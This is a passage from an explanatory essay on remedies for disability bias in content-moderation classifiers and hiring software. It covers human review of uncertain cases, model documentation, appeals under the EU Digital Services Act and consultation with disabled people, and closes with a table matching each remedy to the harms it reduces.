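Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers reduces errors, though less for comments about some groups. When Surana's ordinary model passed on the least certain 30% of comments, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But for comments about white people, the rate stayed at least 11 percentage points higher than for comments that named no group, because the model often made mistakes with high confidence. On a site with 10,000 comments a day, reviewers would have to read 3,000 of them, which would take 30 hours of work a day at 100 comments an hour.

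A site can also stop removing posts automatically and use the score only to organise its moderators' work. Dixon and colleagues note that if moderators group comments by score but publish each batch all at once, a biased score may not disadvantage any writer. Everyone must then wait until the whole batch has been reviewed, which might be acceptable under a newspaper article but would disrupt a live conversation. The site can avoid this delay by publishing everything immediately and reviewing it later, but disabled readers may then see abuse before a moderator does.

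Small sites may not need a classifier. If a site gets 300 comments a day, one moderator could read them all in three hours and would know the regular members, including which of them call themselves "crips". This stops working long before a site reaches the size of TikTok, and moderators have their own prejudices.

### Publishing what a classifier does

Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a language model also publish its intended and unintended uses, its training data and its known biases. Before installing a classifier, a forum owner could then learn that it gives comments a higher score when they contain the word "autistic".

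This matters now to sites that have to replace Perspective. Jigsaw tells them that it has inspired various other tools. To compare these tools, a site would need to know which version of each the developers tested, which disability terms they used, and how many harmless comments each version flags at several thresholds. It also helps to publish individual decisions, as Hu did for every model and test item, so that other researchers can look for patterns that don't show up in the averages.

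A published number can also mislead. A company could quote the small disability gap that Achara and Chhabra found for OpenAI's service as evidence of fairness, even though they only compared one kind of disability with others. Documentation doesn't itself correct a bias, so it helps only if someone reads it and then chooses another tool, changes the threshold or puts pressure on the developer. The main burden is repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

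### Reasons and appeals

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must tell the user why and whether it used automation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users must also be able to complain about demoted posts, not only removed ones. The law therefore covers the kind of hidden limits that TikTok placed on disabled users in 2019. Staff must supervise complaint decisions, so a platform can't leave an appeal entirely to another classifier.

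Appeals restore many posts, but they take energy, and someone with chronic fatigue may have to choose between appealing and doing the day's other tasks. A warning that lets the writer post anyway doesn't restrict anything, so the writer probably has no legal right to an explanation or an appeal.

Users who lose an appeal can go to one of eleven certified dispute bodies. The service is currently free for users, and the platform pays even if it wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the fees reward these bodies for handling many cases rather than for handling them well. This could matter particularly in disability cases, because it takes time to decide whether a joke about "cripples" is abuse or a disabled person's own humour.

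Recent changes mostly make it easier to report content. Meta has promised that people will be able to reach its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. That should help disabled people who receive threats, but a great deal of ableism is legal. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in the German article *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that unjustified account bans remain an unsolved problem. Creators with dwarfism have described losing TikTok accounts this way.

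The law's rules for the largest platforms could reach further than individual appeals. They apply to services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the Commission added Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create for fundamental rights, including dignity, free expression and non-discrimination. To detect bias that no single user could prove, a regulator could ask Reddit how often it wrongly removes comments that mention a disability, compared with similar comments that don't.

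### Who decides what counts as harm?

Every remedy so far depends on someone deciding which sentences are harmless. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that disability communities should help set the aims of any fix. Article 4 of the UN disability convention similarly requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through the organisations that represent them, on decisions that concern them.

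*DisaBench* in effect gave disabled contributors a veto over one part of the work, the list of harm categories. Microsoft's researchers held five one-hour online workshops, then refined the list in five working sessions. The team dropped any harm that the contributors didn't recognise as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

That power covered the list of harms but not whether Microsoft should release a product. A rater with no personal experience of disability settled the annotators' disputes, judging 86 of the 143 disputed answers safe. The researchers acknowledge that working for a company that builds AI systems may have drawn them towards harms that a company can fix.

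The team found workshop participants through a disability employee network, so people without jobs probably had little say, though hiring systems may affect them most. The paper mentions no payment for the workshops. Employees may have attended during paid hours, but a company that asks the public to do the same work unpaid will hear mainly from people who can afford to work for free. Consultation is also a token gesture if the company has already decided what to build. One way to check is to ask what it changed or cancelled as a result of the consultation.

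Paying people and giving them power doesn't make them agree. The four *DisaBench* annotators rated how harmful each test prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own disability, so a team without a Deaf member would probably underrate harms to Deaf people. Yet all four ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order.

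A company could use that agreement to decide which harms to work on first, while allowing for disagreement about where to draw the line. It could stop treating either "disabled person" or "person with a disability" as a mistake, since each has many supporters. For remarks that some disabled people find hurtful and others don't mind, it could let readers set their own filters and remove only clearer cases. A majority vote is simpler, but if 60% of annotators find a word acceptable, it always overrides the other 40%.

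### Should the system exist at all?

Some disability scholars think making a system fairer can be the wrong goal. Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) that a narrow focus on fairness can strengthen inequalities of power. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from images. Even if it were equally accurate for boys and girls, it would still reinforce the authority of medical gatekeepers over autistic people's lives. They want researchers to ask about justice, including who controls a technology and whom it serves.

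Their examples come from computer vision, but the argument also applies to some uses of text classifiers. Suppose a company adjusts a hiring test so that autistic and non-autistic applicants get the same average score. If the test has nothing to do with the job, the company is still rejecting people for no good reason, and can now advertise the test as fair. The adjustment may also take time and money that could have gone into a better way of hiring.

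The main argument against switching the software off is that disabled people would still be harmed. On an unmoderated site, they would meet more of the abuse that already silences some of them. Human recruiters also discriminate against disabled applicants, so someone who would be denied an interview either way has little reason to prefer a human recruiter.

This reply is stronger for moderation than for hiring. Stopping abuse is a legitimate aim, and large sites can't do it by hand, so there is a good case for repairing a biased toxicity classifier while limiting what it can do without human review. An employer with 200 applications can read them, and can limit its own prejudices by using structured interviews or samples of real work. The employer should have to show that its software treats disabled applicants better than those alternatives would. If the software measures something irrelevant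 to the job, the employer should drop it, because retraining won't make the measurement relevant.

### Matching remedies to harms

| Remedy | Harm it can reduce | Harm it can't reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmless examples | Over-flagging of ordinary self-descriptions | Condescension without rude words | Finding and labelling suitable text |
| Train on sentence pairs | Score differences for the words in the pairs | Over-flagging of words left out of the pairs | More missed abuse |
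| Hide disability mentions | Lower rankings for CVs that name a disability | Penalties for employment gaps, or irrelevant tests | Lost context and lost requests for accommodation |
| Raise the threshold | Wrongly hidden posts and needless warnings | Silence caused by abuse | More abuse stays up |
| Send uncertain cases to people | Errors that the model is unsure about | Errors that the model is sure about | Moderators' time, and delay |
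| Drop automatic removal | Posts lost without any human check | Reviewers' own prejudice | Slower publication, or longer exposure to abuse |
| Use no classifier | Every harm that starts with a biased score | Discrimination by moderators and recruiters | Labour, and more abuse on large sites |
| Publish uses and known biases | Harm from choosing an unsuitable model | Bias in a model that sites keep using | New tests for every version |
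| Give reasons and appeals | Wrong removals and hidden limits on reach | Self-censorship after a warning | Users' effort and staff time |
| Give disabled people a say | Rules that treat people's own words as insults | Harm from decisions outside their control | Fair pay and slower development |
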